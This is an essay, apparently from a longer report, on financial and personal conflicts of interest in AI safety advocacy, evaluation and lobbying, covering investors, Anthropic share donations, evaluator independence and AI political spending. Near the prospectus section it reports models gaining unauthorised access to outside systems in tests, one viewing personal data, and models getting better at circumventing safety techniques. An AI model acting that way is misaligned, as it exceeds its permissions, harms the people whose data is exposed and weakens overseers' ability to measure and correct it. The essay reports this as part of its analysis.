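Investors who call the danger exaggerated tend to have much more money at stake than campaigners who stress it. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz has invested in OpenAI, Mistral and other AI companies, and is one of the main funders of the political fund Leading the Future. Its co-founder Marc Andreessen argued in his 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World* that the fear of AI deciding to kill people is a category error. Jensen Huang, who has complained about the influence of "doomers", runs Nvidia, which supplies chips to nearly every frontier AI company, and owns more than 3 per cent of it. David Sacks kept hundreds of technology investments while he advised the White House on AI.

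A law that slowed AI development would probably lower all three men's returns. Their arguments may still be sincere, because their beliefs may have come before their investments. People who think a technology is safe and useful are more likely to invest in it, just as people who think it dangerous are more likely to work for a campaign against it. On Thompson's tests, though, the investors' conflicts are more severe than those of campaign staff, because their stakes are so large relative to any normal salary. An official's conflict is worse still, because he can act on his opinion.

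Several people who warn about AI also invest in it. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021, pays for much AI safety work, and has signed calls to halt the development of the most powerful systems. If governments did as he asks, his Anthropic shares would probably lose value.

Leopold Aschenbrenner has a financial interest in the progress he forecasts. In June 2024, two months after OpenAI dismissed him, he published *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays arguing that AGI by 2027 was plausible and that companies were guarding their secrets badly. He also started an investment firm to bet on AGI. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2025 that the firm managed more than $1.5 billion, held shares in chip makers and power companies and a stake in Anthropic, and had gained 47 per cent after fees in the first half of that year. Critics suspected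 that he was promoting his own investments.

Aschenbrenner had disclosed the firm and its main backers on the website that carried the essays. He has presented his views as the reason for the investments and as his advantage over fund managers in New York. Putting money behind a forecast is good evidence that the forecaster believes it, but once he has bought the shares, he profits whenever he persuades other people to buy them. His fund gives him a reason to predict fast progress and enormous spending on computers but no reason to recommend a pause, and he did not recommend one. American rules require large funds to publish most of their holdings in listed American companies every quarter, so readers can see more of his position than they could of Sacks's.

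### From Anthropic's shares to charities

Anthropic matches the shares its employees give to charity, on terms that depend on when they joined. Staff hired up to 2024 could pledge as much as half their equity, and the company would add three shares for every one they gave. For staff hired since 2025, Anthropic's *Shape how AI meets the world* describes a match "at a 1:1 ratio, up to 25% of your equity grant". The company has apparently honoured the older terms for people who had already pledged.

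Suppose two employees each receive 1,000 shares and pledge as much as the match allows. The one who joined in 2022 gives 500 shares and Anthropic adds 1,500, so charities get 2,000. The one who joined in 2026 gives 250 and the company adds 250, so charities get 500. The early staff therefore direct a disproportionate share of the money, and many of them came from the AI safety community and from effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good.

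Anthropic pays its part in Class N shares, which ordinarily carry no votes, so the recipients get wealth without a say in how the company is run. Other shareholders bear the cost because each new share slightly reduces their stake. In *Anthropic’s Big Charity Bill for Shareholders*, Weinberg reported that the company had disclosed this cost to prospective investors as a non-cash expense.

The seven founders have made a much bigger promise, to give away 80 per cent of their equity, or $112 billion according to Pollard. That would leave them $28 billion, or $4 billion each if they own equal amounts. The company also plans to put 5 per cent of its shares into an Anthropic Public Benefit Fund.

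Giving equity away reduces the donor's personal interest in the share price, but the donor may still care about it. A founder who wants to pay for malaria nets has as much reason to hope for a high price as one who wants to spend the money on themselves. Not all the money will go to AI safety. Charities working on global poverty and animal welfare are also preparing for it, and the US Treasury secretary has said that at least one founder will donate to a savings scheme for American children.

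A charity that receives shares has to decide whether to keep them. Take a safety group with 100,000 Anthropic shares that it is free to sell, and use the prices from the first days of trading:

| What the group does | At the offering price ($83) | At the opening price ($111.50) | At the close on 20 November ($88.30) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps every share | $8.30 million | $11.15 million | $8.83 million |
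| Sells half at the opening price | $8.30 million | $11.15 million | $9.99 million |
| Sells everything at the opening price | $8.30 million | $11.15 million | $11.15 million |

The group lost $2.32 million within days by keeping every share, and it also acquired a financial interest in Anthropic's reputation. If it published a damaging report on Claude and the share price fell by 5 per cent from $88.30, it would lose about $440,000, enough to pay several researchers, whereas a group that had sold all its donated shares would lose nothing.

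Selling the shares at once does not remove every interest. If the group expects another 100,000 shares in the spring, the same fall would reduce the value of that gift by $440,000, and the donors could change their minds. Many use donor-advised funds, accounts from which the donor recommends grants after giving up ownership of the money. An employee who dislikes a group's report on her company can recommend a different group next time. A charity can limit this risk by selling promptly, keeping a reserve, and finding donors with no connection to the company, but such donors are getting harder to find as Anthropic's money spreads.

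### The charge of an "Anthropic network"

Dustin Moskovitz, Coefficient Giving's main donor, and his wife, Cari Tuna, were early investors in Anthropic. Kevin Bass (2026), a commentator on X, claimed that their foundation held more than $7.7 billion of Anthropic stock, up from $500 million about 16 months earlier, and that METR and many groups that warn about AI depended on it. He concluded that METR was "on Anthropic's payroll" and that none of these organisations could afford to let the company fail. Three days later, the Washington Examiner published a milder version of the accusation, Crozier's *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells* (2026).

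According to Pollard, a spokesperson for the couple told the New York Times that they had moved their stake into a nonprofit in 2025 so that they would not profit personally. The transfer answers a charge of private greed but not Bass's charge, because a nonprofit that owns the shares can give away more when they rise.

Bass's claim about a payroll is wrong, because METR does not take payment from AI companies for its evaluations. It received a $17 million grant in 2024 through the Audacious Project, a group of donors convened by TED, the conference organiser. Money from a donor who owns shares in a company is also a weaker tie than money from the company itself. For METR to be lenient towards Anthropic for that reason, its staff would have to believe that their findings could noticeably move the share price, that the donor would then cut their grants, and that no one else would replace the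 money.

The record also includes considerable open hostility. Open Philanthropy had earlier given the Center for AI Safety millions of dollars, yet on 18 November, just before the listing, the center issued a press release titled *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026). It had joined a coalition that accused the company of recklessly racing to build AI that improves itself. Adler told Nolan that many researchers he knows consider Anthropic "the most likely company to get everyone killed". Anthropic replied that it wants companies to compete on safety and remains true to that vision. METR itself has questioned the methodology of a risk report. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026) covers this dispute and others.

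Bass is more convincing when he says that money makes a message louder. A donor can do this without changing anyone's opinion. If Anthropic's rise lets donors hire twice as many people who already fear AI, the public will hear twice as many warnings, with no change in the evidence. Money from Leading the Future amplifies reassurance in the same way. The number of organisations that hold a view is therefore a poor guide to its merit when a few wealthy donors fund most of them.

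### Open Philanthropy, OpenAI and Anthropic

Open Philanthropy's ties to AI companies go back to 2017, when it granted $30 million over three years to OpenAI, then a nonprofit. Holden Karnofsky, who ran Open Philanthropy, took a seat on OpenAI's board as part of the arrangement. The published explanation of the grant disclosed that two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were technical advisers to Open Philanthropy and shared a house with Karnofsky, and that Karnofsky was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela.

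Critics have since objected to the personal ties and to the grant's purpose, because it helped a company that went on to speed up the AI race. Open Philanthropy justified the grant by saying it expected most of the benefit to come from influence over OpenAI's approach to safety, rather than from the research the money would fund. It disclosed the relationships before anyone exposed them, but that could not show whether it would have given strangers $30 million for the same proposal. A decision by people without such ties would have been better evidence, although Open Philanthropy was a small organisation in a field where most experts knew one another.

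Karnofsky left OpenAI's board in 2021, when Daniela Amodei, by then his wife, was helping to start Anthropic. His departure ended a conflict between his duty to one company and his family's interest in another. When he joined Anthropic himself in early 2025, Fortune (2025) noted that three close family members now had influential roles there. The company replied that he was a "member of the technical staff" who worked on its Responsible Scaling Policy and other safety planning, and that he reported to Jared Kaplan, the chief science officer. His wife, the company's president, therefore does not manage him directly. But Kaplan is also a co-founder, and the policy Karnofsky works on can delay products that his household profits from.

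Karnofsky had always been open about his wife's position, and the marriage gave him a large financial interest in Anthropic years before he worked there. Taking the job therefore changed his conflict of interest less than the headlines implied. The conflict mattered more earlier, when he helped direct the largest source of money for AI safety while his family's fortune depended on one of the companies the grantees were studying.

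Other staff have followed the same route. Joe Carlsmith, who had led Open Philanthropy's research into how soon advanced AI might arrive and how dangerous it might be, left for Anthropic in November 2025 to help design Claude's character. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (Carlsmith, 2025), he said that he spoke only for himself and that he had shown the post to both organisations' communications staff before publishing it. Few people who change jobs volunteer that they have done this, and knowing it lets readers allow for what he might have left out.

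### A stake in safety testing, and a secret sponsor

In 2024, opponents of the California bill SB 1047 accused Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, of campaigning for a law that would send customers to his own business. The center's lobbying arm was a sponsor of the bill, which would have made developers of the most expensive models write safety plans and hire outside auditors. In July, while legislators were debating it, Gray Swan, a company that tests and secures AI systems, announced its launch. Hendrycks was a co-founder and owned part of the company.

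He replied by giving up his shares, saying he wanted to send a clear signal. He challenged the venture capitalists who opposed the bill to do the same if their motives were pure, but they did not. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September.

The accusation had some force, because a law that requires safety work creates demand for companies that do it, and a co-founder could reasonably expect to benefit. But Hendrycks had been warning about AI for years before Gray Swan existed, so the stake cannot explain why he held his views. Divesting completely answered the financial part of the complaint. As an adviser to Elon Musk's company xAI, he has avoided the problem from the start by taking a salary of one dollar and no equity. Venture capitalists could hardly have divested too, since owning shares in technology companies is their job. Their financial interest is a reason to discount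 their testimony, but it is not evidence that they were wrong about the bill.

Epoch AI, a research institute that measures AI progress, was criticised for its secrecy about who funded one of its benchmarks. In November 2024 it released FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems written by more than 60 mathematicians. On 20 December OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25 per cent of them, whereas earlier models had solved less than 2 per cent. Epoch revealed only then that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark. OpenAI also had access to most of the problems and solutions, and many of the contributors had not known who was paying.

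Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch's associate director, admitted that the institute had made a mistake. He said its contract had forbidden it to disclose the funding until around the time of o3's launch, and that it should have bargained harder for the right to tell contributors. OpenAI had promised verbally not to train on the problems, and Epoch was keeping a separate set that OpenAI could not see. The public version of o3 scored about 10 per cent when Epoch tested it in April 2025. OpenAI had announced its result for a different version with more computing power, and Epoch had since changed the set of problems, so this score does not show that OpenAI cheated. But readers in December 2024 had no way to allow for OpenAI's access to the problems, and OpenAI could easily have put its promise in writing.

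### What evaluators accept, and what they need

These cases involved different safeguards. Disclosure was the easiest, but it failed completely when it came late. Divestment worked for Hendrycks because he had one small stake that was easy to give up, an option that an Anthropic employee in a lock-up period doesn't have. Karnofsky could step down from a board, but that didn't remove the conflict created by his marriage. For an organisation whose whole value lies in its judgement of AI companies, the most convincing policy is to refuse their money.

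METR follows that policy for its evaluations, although it has accepted free model access and computing credits. The credits are worth money, but METR can use them only to run models, and no one's salary depends on them. Epoch still does commissioned work for AI companies. After the FrontierMath affair, it promised to tell contributors more clearly from the outset who was funding a project and who would see the data. The British institute is publicly funded, so a company cannot threaten its budget.

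None of these policies removes the need for access. An evaluator that has to wait until a model is on sale can run the same tests as any customer, but cannot warn anyone before the release or examine the safeguards from the inside. Companies decide who gets early access, when and on what terms. METR's report on OpenAI's GPT-5, published in August 2025, shows how those terms can limit an evaluator's independence. OpenAI gave METR unusually sensitive information about how it had trained the model, on the condition that its communications and legal staff approve the report before publication. METR was not paid for the work, but OpenAI could still have blocked its findings. METR disclosed the condition in the report, so readers could at least take it into account.

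According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic has said it will host embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company. They would see much more than a visitor with a few weeks' access to a model. But they would also socialize with the people they assess, and might come to want jobs there. A sensible contract would guarantee access for a fixed period whatever the evaluators found, let them publish without the company's approval except where trade secrets are at stake, and bar the company from hiring them for a year or two afterwards.

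How much independence an evaluator should give up for access depends on the task. An evaluator testing whether a new model can help build a weapon mainly needs early access, and other testers can repeat much of the work once the model is public. The evaluator can reasonably accept some restrictions in exchange, if it publishes them. An evaluator judging whether a company has kept its safety promises needs both internal records and the freedom to report a breach. A company with something to hide has a strong incentive to withhold one or the other, and can do so until the law gives evaluators a right to both.

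## The charge that warnings serve the companies that give them

Most companies play down the dangers of what they sell, but the heads of the leading AI companies have told legislators, reporters and investors that their technology might end humanity. Many critics think these warnings are good for business. They may advertise the product, since software that could wipe out humanity must be very powerful. They may also persuade governments to write rules that smaller rivals can't afford to follow.

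### Who has made the accusation

The claim that warnings are a form of advertising is older than ChatGPT. In February 2019 OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2, an early text generator, because it feared misuse, and some researchers dismissed the decision as a publicity stunt. OpenAI released the full model that November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. In their book *The AI Con* (2025), the linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna argue that people who predict doom and people who predict paradise both exaggerate what the technology can do.

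Axios' *AI CEOs are scaring America*, from March 2026, explains why the warnings appeal to investors. If AI is immensely powerful and dangerous, it seems to follow that only a few companies can build it safely. Steve Dowling, a former technology executive, called the warnings "part fundraising" and partly a way for the companies to justify their existence. Axios also acknowledged that the chief executives might simply be honest.

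The claim about rules became prominent in October 2023. Andrew Ng, who co-founded the Google Brain research team and now invests in AI startups, told the Australian Financial Review that some large companies were stoking fear of extinction because they did not want to compete with open-source models, which anyone can download and adapt. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis of trying to capture regulation of the industry. LeCun had an interest too, because Meta was giving away its Llama models and stood to lose from limits on doing so.

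David Sacks made the best-known version of the accusation in October 2025, while advising Trump on AI. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, had just published an essay, *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear*. Clark compared people facing AI to a child frightened of shapes in a dark bedroom, except that when the light comes on, the creatures are real. He wrote that he was deeply afraid and wanted the public to press companies for more information. Sacks replied on X that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and blamed it for a rush of state laws that he said was hurting startups.

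Clark called the attack perplexing. A week later Amodei published a longer reply, saying that harming startups would make no sense because they were among Anthropic's most important customers. He also pointed out that California's SB 53, which the company had endorsed, exempted businesses with less than $500 million in annual revenue.

### Bootleggers and Baptists

An industry can benefit from a rule without anyone lying about the reasons for it. Bruce Yandle, an economist who had worked at the Federal Trade Commission, explained how in a 1983 article for the magazine *Regulation*, using the example of laws against selling alcohol on Sundays. Baptists supported these laws because they thought Sunday drinking was wrong, while bootleggers profited because the legal shops were shut. Politicians could please both groups while quoting only the Baptists. Yandle thought regulations with both kinds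 of supporter were especially likely to last.

Baptists and bootleggers both want the shops closed, but Baptists want people to drink less, and bootleggers would oppose a law that actually stopped people drinking. The details of the rule someone supports are therefore better evidence of their motives than the support itself. An AI company that wanted only protection from competitors would favour licences, paperwork with high fixed costs and limits on open models, but would resist giving anyone the power to stop its releases.

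Marc Andreessen applied the model to AI in his 2023 essay, with safety campaigners as the Baptists and AI chief executives as the bootleggers. It fits his own side just as well, since people who sincerely believe that regulation stifles invention supply a respectable reason for light rules, and investors such as Andreessen profit from such rules. One person can also be both. An Anthropic founder may fear AI and also own billions of dollars' worth of a company that would do well under the rules he recommends.

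Many safety campaigners have turned against Anthropic, if they were ever its allies in this way. Nolan reports that on the day the company went public, more than 100 protesters gathered outside its San Francisco headquarters to demand a ban on AI systems that build their own successors. Jacob Coxon was among them.

### Whether the argument holds

The charge is that companies gain more than they lose by warning about AI, that they warn because of that gain, and that listeners should therefore discount the warnings.

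Companies probably do gain something from their warnings. Axios notes that Anthropic raised $30 billion in February 2026, at a valuation of $380 billion, while Amodei was arguing that careful developers should build the most powerful AI before careless ones did. The company's reputation for caution also helped it recruit from the AI safety community. But investors had more ordinary reasons to buy. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter alone was $16.8 billion, according to Mowshowitz. *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026), by Campaign Legal Center, which wants stricter campaign finance laws, put the value of both OpenAI and Anthropic at close to $1 trillion in September, although Anthropic had made danger much more central to its image.

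Rules can also favour large companies even when they apply to everyone. Suppose a safety law costs each developer $10 million a year. That is 2 per cent of revenue for a company that takes in $500 million, whereas Anthropic took in $10 million about every 80 minutes last summer. Legislators have tried to prevent this by exempting small companies. SB 1047 would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train, and the main duties in SB 53 begin at $500 million in revenue. Few startups come near either figure, so the burden falls mostly on the large companies that critics accuse of wanting such rules. Ng and LeCun had a better case on open models, because a developer cannot shut down copies that strangers have downloaded. Early drafts of SB 1047 alarmed open-model developers for this reason, until amendments limited the shutdown duty to copies under the developer's control.

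The harm that warnings do to AI companies is easier to document than the benefit. Axios cites an NBC News poll of 1,000 voters in which 26 per cent viewed AI positively, and reports that several chief executives privately feared a movement to ban it. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures in November 2026. Electricity bills and fear for jobs probably contributed more to that result than talk of extinction, but frightening the public can't have helped the companies.

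Anthropic also faces political risks. *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company told investors its views could lead to investigations, selective enforcement, worse treatment in government contracts or visa trouble for its staff. Its most expensive dispute with the government, however, arose from its refusal to allow uses such as mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. According to *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026), Trump said in February that he had told federal agencies to stop using the company's technology because of this refusal. The refusal is evidence that Anthropic will sometimes accept losses for a principle, but not that it loses money by talking about extinction. Nobody has measured whether the gains from warnings exceed the losses, so critics who assume they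 do are guessing.

People may give a profitable warning for reasons other than profit. In 2011, Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, called AI his number one risk for this century. The company was then about a year old and had no product to sell. Altman wrote in February 2015, before OpenAI existed, that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival. That May, in a private email to Elon Musk that became public through Musk's lawsuit, he wrote that people almost certainly could not be stopped from developing AI and that it would be good if someone other than Google developed it first. The email suggests that Altman did not invent the fear for public use, but it is weaker evidence because Musk was already afraid of AI and Altman wanted his backing.

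Self-interest could still explain which warnings the public hears. If investors prefer founders who describe their technology as world-changing and dangerous, those founders will end up running the largest companies and addressing the largest audiences, even if they are all sincere.

If the gain to a company fully explained its warning, the company would have issued the warning whether or not AI was dangerous. Listeners should then leave their view of the danger unchanged, rather than conclude that AI is safer than they had thought.

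### What the companies did about particular laws

In May 2023 Altman asked the US Senate for an agency that would license the most powerful models, which is close to what someone trying to keep out competitors would request. But once legislators began to write bills, OpenAI mostly resisted them. In May 2025 Altman told senators that it would be "disastrous" to make companies get the government's approval before releasing a model.

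The table shows what four companies did about three state bills and about federal pre-emption, meaning a national law that overrides state laws.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (California, vetoed 2024) | Opposed | Asked for changes, then cautiously favourable | Opposed | Opposed |
| SB 53 (California, signed 2025) | Asked the governor to accept compliance with federal or European arrangements instead | Endorsed | No public endorsement | Called it a positive step after it was signed |
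| RAISE Act (New York, signed 2025) | Supported the amended law | Criticised an early version, supported the amended law | No public endorsement | Opposed through the AI Alliance, a trade body it co-founded |
| Federal pre-emption | In favour | Against a ten-year ban on state laws in 2025; proposed its own form of pre-emption in 2026 | In favour | In favour |

Anthropic's position on SB 1047 is often misreported. In a July 2024 letter, the company declined to support the bill as written and asked for amendments. Lansing (2026), in *Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules*, describes this as publicly opposing the bill. A month after the letter, when legislators had adopted many of the amendments, Amodei wrote to Governor Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, though he was not certain. The amendments had weakened the bill, notably by limiting the state's power to sue before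 any harm had occurred.

The RAISE Act, like SB 53, requires the largest developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. In June 2025 Clark complained that an early version could impose fines of millions of dollars for minor technical violations and so endanger smaller companies. His complaint is some evidence against the charge that he wanted to crush them.

OpenAI, Google and Meta passed up several chances to get strict rules, which counts against the charge that large AI companies want such rules to shut out small rivals. Their record looks more like that of an ordinary industry trying to avoid regulation, which is what most of the specialists interviewed by Wei and colleagues feared. The accusation that companies use fear to shape regulation in their favor therefore rests mainly on the case of Anthropic.

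Anthropic's motives became harder to judge in October 2026, when Politico published a federal bill that the company had been circulating privately in Congress. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) summarises the terms. The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of a catastrophe, with the same casualty and damage thresholds as SB 53. Outside evaluators would examine companies regularly, and the companies could pay them as long as the fee did not depend on the result.

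Anthropic's draft AI bill made safety campaigners furious. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) argues that the draft would make a dangerous model harder to stop than it is today. To block a model, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court, which would weigh the harm that blocking it would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode noted that the bill did not also require the court to consider the harm of leaving the model on sale. The bill would also override state laws on frontier AI, including SB 53 and the RAISE Act, without letting the department set standards of its own. Hashim considers it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, introduced in Congress in July, although he prefers the Anthropic bill's provisions on security and on AI that automates research.

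Anthropic replied that the draft contained proposals it had openly advocated since June. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that the company would rewrite part of the text. Anthropic's head of federal affairs conceded that the wording on pre-emption was "not precise enough".

By Yandle's reasoning, the draft looks self-interested in one respect, because it would make Anthropic's own releases harder to stop. But it would do little to keep out small competitors. Evaluators could certify themselves, and Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, expects them to compete by offering cheap and undemanding audits. Anthropic seems to fear the government more than its rivals, which is understandable after its year of disputes with the Trump administration. The draft gives little support to the theory that Anthropic spreads fear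 to win burdensome rules, though it does suggest that the company's commercial interests shape the rules it asks for.

### Lobbying, elections and staff donations

Anthropic spent $3.53 million on federal lobbying in the first half of 2026 and OpenAI spent $2.22 million, according to the Revolving Door Project. The project also lists payments to outside lobbying firms of $1.54 million by Anthropic and $660,000 by OpenAI, but a company's total normally includes such payments, so adding them could count the same money twice. Older technology companies spend far more. Meta reported about $24 million for all of 2024 and Google's parent company about $15 million, though much of that had nothing to do with AI. The totals also do not show what the companies lobbied for, and Anthropic pays lobbyists both to promote some regulation and to soften other parts of it.

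Supporters of light rules and supporters of stricter ones each have a network of super PACs, which can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future, which wants light rules and a single national standard, launched in August 2025 with about $100 million. *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026) reports that Andreessen and his business partner Ben Horowitz each gave it $25 million, and that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife gave $25 million between them. The rival network, Public First, wants stronger safeguards. Its nonprofit arm received $20 million from Anthropic in February 2026 and another $20 million in July, according to Reuters' *Anthropic to donate $20 million to US political group* (2026).

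Sledge (2026) reports in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that Anthropic barred the nonprofit from using its money on elections, and that Amodei personally gave $1 million to Public First. Anthropic's condition is less restrictive than it sounds, because a group that can use Anthropic's money for its other work can spend more of its other donors' money on campaigns. Gold reported for CNN that Chris Lehane told OpenAI's staff in February that the company would not contribute to political action committees or to nonprofits of this type. But according to the Revolving Door Project, OpenAI has funded a committee that promotes a California ballot initiative on children's safety.

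AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats in this election cycle. The two networks, Leading the Future and Public First, put $50.7 million into primaries, more than two-fifths of it into one contest in New York. There, Leading the Future spent over $8.1 million to defeat Alex Bores, a state legislator who had co-written the RAISE Act, and Public First spent about $15 million to support him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety, so the result was hardly a vote for light regulation. In the general election, most Republicans backed by either network lost. Leading the Future finished with just over $20 million, and Altman said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

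Public First outspent its rival in the race that mattered most to both, so the money does not only support people who play down AI's risks. But OpenAI's president and some of the company's investors paid to fight regulation, which contradicts the idea that the AI industry as a whole wants it.

During the campaign one of Bores's opponents, Jack Schlossberg, called the race "a civil war between OpenAI and Anthropic", according to Fortune (2026). Bores replied that it set one ideology against another. Donations by OpenAI's staff support his view. Pho and Waldron found that the company's top-donating employees gave hundreds of thousands of dollars to Bores and to groups backing him, while Brockman was funding the campaign to beat him. One research engineer gave $200,000 to a super PAC that supported Bores. If the race had been about which company would prosper, these employees would have been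 donating to make their own shares less valuable.

Anthropic's staff gave much more, but their donations are less informative because their convictions align with their employer's interests. Transformer's *AI safety’s ‘hard money’ may be its secret weapon in the midterms* counted 302 donations worth more than $880,000 by the end of March 2026. The average was more than $12,500 per donor, which implies about 70 donors. Neither group of donors represents a whole workforce, since few employees give large sums to politicians and those who do tend to have strong views.

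Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic is launching a 'presidential engagement' effort to advise candidates*, reports that Anthropic is also hiring someone to offer AI policy education to 2028 presidential candidates in both parties and to run its political funding. Bruce Freed of the Center for Political Accountability thinks the company wants to shape regulation or stave it off. A company that sincerely wanted AI regulated would also try to shape the rules, so the programme is consistent with either sincere concern or self-interest.

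### Warnings in a share prospectus

Some readers saw Anthropic's prospectus as the ultimate advertisement, because in it the company told investors that its product might threaten humanity. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, calculated that its risk section was 69,800 words long, compared with 15,600 in Meta's. Mills also noted that every company going public has to list its risks.

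Shareholders can sue a company for hiding risks, which encourages companies to list many of them. A company that left an important fact out of its registration statement cannot defend itself by showing that it made an honest mistake, whereas listing a danger that never materialises does a company little harm. Many shareholders might sue after a government ban or a disaster short of human extinction. Anthropic's executives and researchers had also discussed the danger in public for years, so leaving it out would have looked like concealment. Its lawyers would have wanted the warning regardless of whether it made Claude sound impressive or how likely Amodei thought a catastrophe was.

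This makes the general warning weak evidence of what Anthropic believes. An article on the website The State of AI argues the opposite. It says that for five years Anthropic could discuss existential risk with few consequences and use it to stand out from competitors, but that the stakes are higher in a document that officers and directors must sign. That argument is stronger for specific facts than for broad fears. Mills reports that Anthropic disclosed that four of its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during tests, and that one of them had viewed someone's personal information. Anthropic also said that its models had become better at getting round some safety techniques, so it might become less able to measure how well they are aligned. Anthropic could be sued over such claims if they were false, and they do not make its models look good.

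### The opposite accusation

Other critics accuse AI companies of playing down danger to keep selling, as tobacco companies did with cancer. This is more familiar behavior for an industry than exaggerating danger. AI companies have an incentive to do it because businesses want software they can trust, and regulators are less likely to interfere with a product that seems safe.

Anthropic's prospectus is also evidence on this charge. Mowshowitz, who thought it played the danger down, also objects that it uses the passive voice for existential risk and presents the difficulty of controlling AI as a fairly ordinary engineering problem. The wording Lansing reproduces supports him. Anthropic wrote that "concerns have been raised" inside and outside the company that advanced AI without proper safeguards could threaten humanity, whereas Evan Hubinger had spoken in his own name and given a probability.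 Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, objects that Anthropic described the risks to shareholders at length and said little about risks to the public. A prospectus exists to inform investors, so this complaint applies to the law as much as to the company.

Coxon's claim that executives sound calmer in the press than in private also suggests that they understate the risks, as does Altman's change of mind on licensing. But Altman may have come to think that a licensing agency would work badly while still thinking AI is just as dangerous.

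A company might exaggerate one danger and minimise another. Talking about superintelligence, which is perhaps years away, makes today's research sound momentous, while a fault in a product already on sale brings lawsuits and cancelled contracts. The Revolving Door Project notes that OpenAI denies accusations, made in several pending lawsuits, that it designed a defective product that encourages suicide. It also notes that trade groups OpenAI works with lobbied against a California bill to restrict children's access to chatbots. If the lawsuits have merit, OpenAI is playing down a present harm, whatever its leaders say about the future. But its denial in court proves little either way, since innocent defendants also deny accusations.

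### Telling sincere warnings from strategic ones

Private records would be the best evidence of whether executives believe their own warnings. The accusation of hype would be hard to reject if they warned the Senate about extinction but told their boards it was far-fetched. Coxon says they sound more frightened in private, which, if true, would support the accusation that they understate the risk in public. Lawsuits occasionally make such records public, and the early emails between OpenAI's founders are mostly consistent with sincere fear. But those emails are about a decade old, and people's beliefs can change once they have a fortune to protect.

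Outsiders can also compare what a company tells different audiences. A sincere company should describe the same danger to investors, customers and legislators, allowing for differences in legal style. If someone collected enough cases, the timing of warnings could also help show whether they are sincere. Strategic warnings should cluster around funding rounds and product launches, while sincere ones should follow new evidence, such as a failed safety test. Companies test models just before launching them, so new evidence and launches often coincide. The most useful cases are therefore warnings that come when the company has nothing to sell or that damage a sale.

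Critics often argue that anyone who believed the warnings would stop building AI. Amodei has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10 and 25 per cent, according to Nolan, and his company, Anthropic, still builds it. But he also believes that others would carry on without him, so if Anthropic stopped alone, it might lose its influence and leave the danger unchanged. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as saying that the company will slow down only if the whole industry does.

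That answer is reasonable, and it suggests a fairer test. A company that would slow down if its rivals did should want a law that can stop any dangerous model, including its own, and should lobby and spend money to pass it. A company that uses fear to gain an advantage would prefer rules that hurt competitors more than itself, or rules that sound strict but are hard to enforce. Anthropic's endorsement of SB 53 and its donations to Public First count modestly in its favour, and its leaked bill counts against it. The revised bill will be more informative, especially if it makes Anthropic's own models easier to block.

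## Whether the source of a warning bears on its truth

Listeners can examine the reasons in an argument, but they have to take the speaker's word for testimony. A mathematical proof is valid or invalid whoever wrote it, and a reader with enough training can check it. When a witness tells a court that a car ran a red light, the jury can't go back and look, so it needs to know whether he had a clear view of the junction and whether the driver owes him money. Most warnings about AI contain both argument and testimony, so a listener has to work out which parts depend on the speaker.

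### When it is fair to bring up the speaker

The genetic fallacy is judging a claim true or false purely by where it came from. The name goes back to a 1934 logic textbook by Morris Cohen and Ernest Nagel. In a common example, August Kekulé said he thought of the ring structure of benzene after dreaming of a snake seizing its own tail. The dream was not evidence about the molecule, but anyone who rejected the ring because of the dream would have been wrong, since later experiments confirmed it.

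To argue ad hominem is to criticise a claim by criticising the person who makes it. Logic textbooks long treated such arguments as mistakes. Douglas Walton, a Canadian philosopher who studied everyday argument, thought many of them were reasonable, and in *Ad Hominem Arguments* (1998) he tried to identify which. He used the term "circumstantial ad hominem" for arguments based on a conflict between a person's words and their conduct. One of his examples is a parent who smokes and tells a child not to. The child can fairly ask whether the parent means it, but would be wrong to conclude that smoking is harmless.

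Walton treated charges of bias separately from circumstantial attacks, although many writers call both circumstantial. In another of his examples, someone who argues that reports of acid rain are exaggerated turns out to sit on the board of a coal company. Listeners who learn this have good reason to ask for evidence instead of taking her word, but they know no more about acid rain than they did before.

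On Walton's account, this kind of criticism is legitimate if listeners were relying on the speaker's honesty or judgement and the circumstance gives real grounds to doubt it. The criticism can reduce their trust in her and oblige her to offer more support for her claim. The critic is wrong to treat it as a refutation or use it to exclude her from the discussion.

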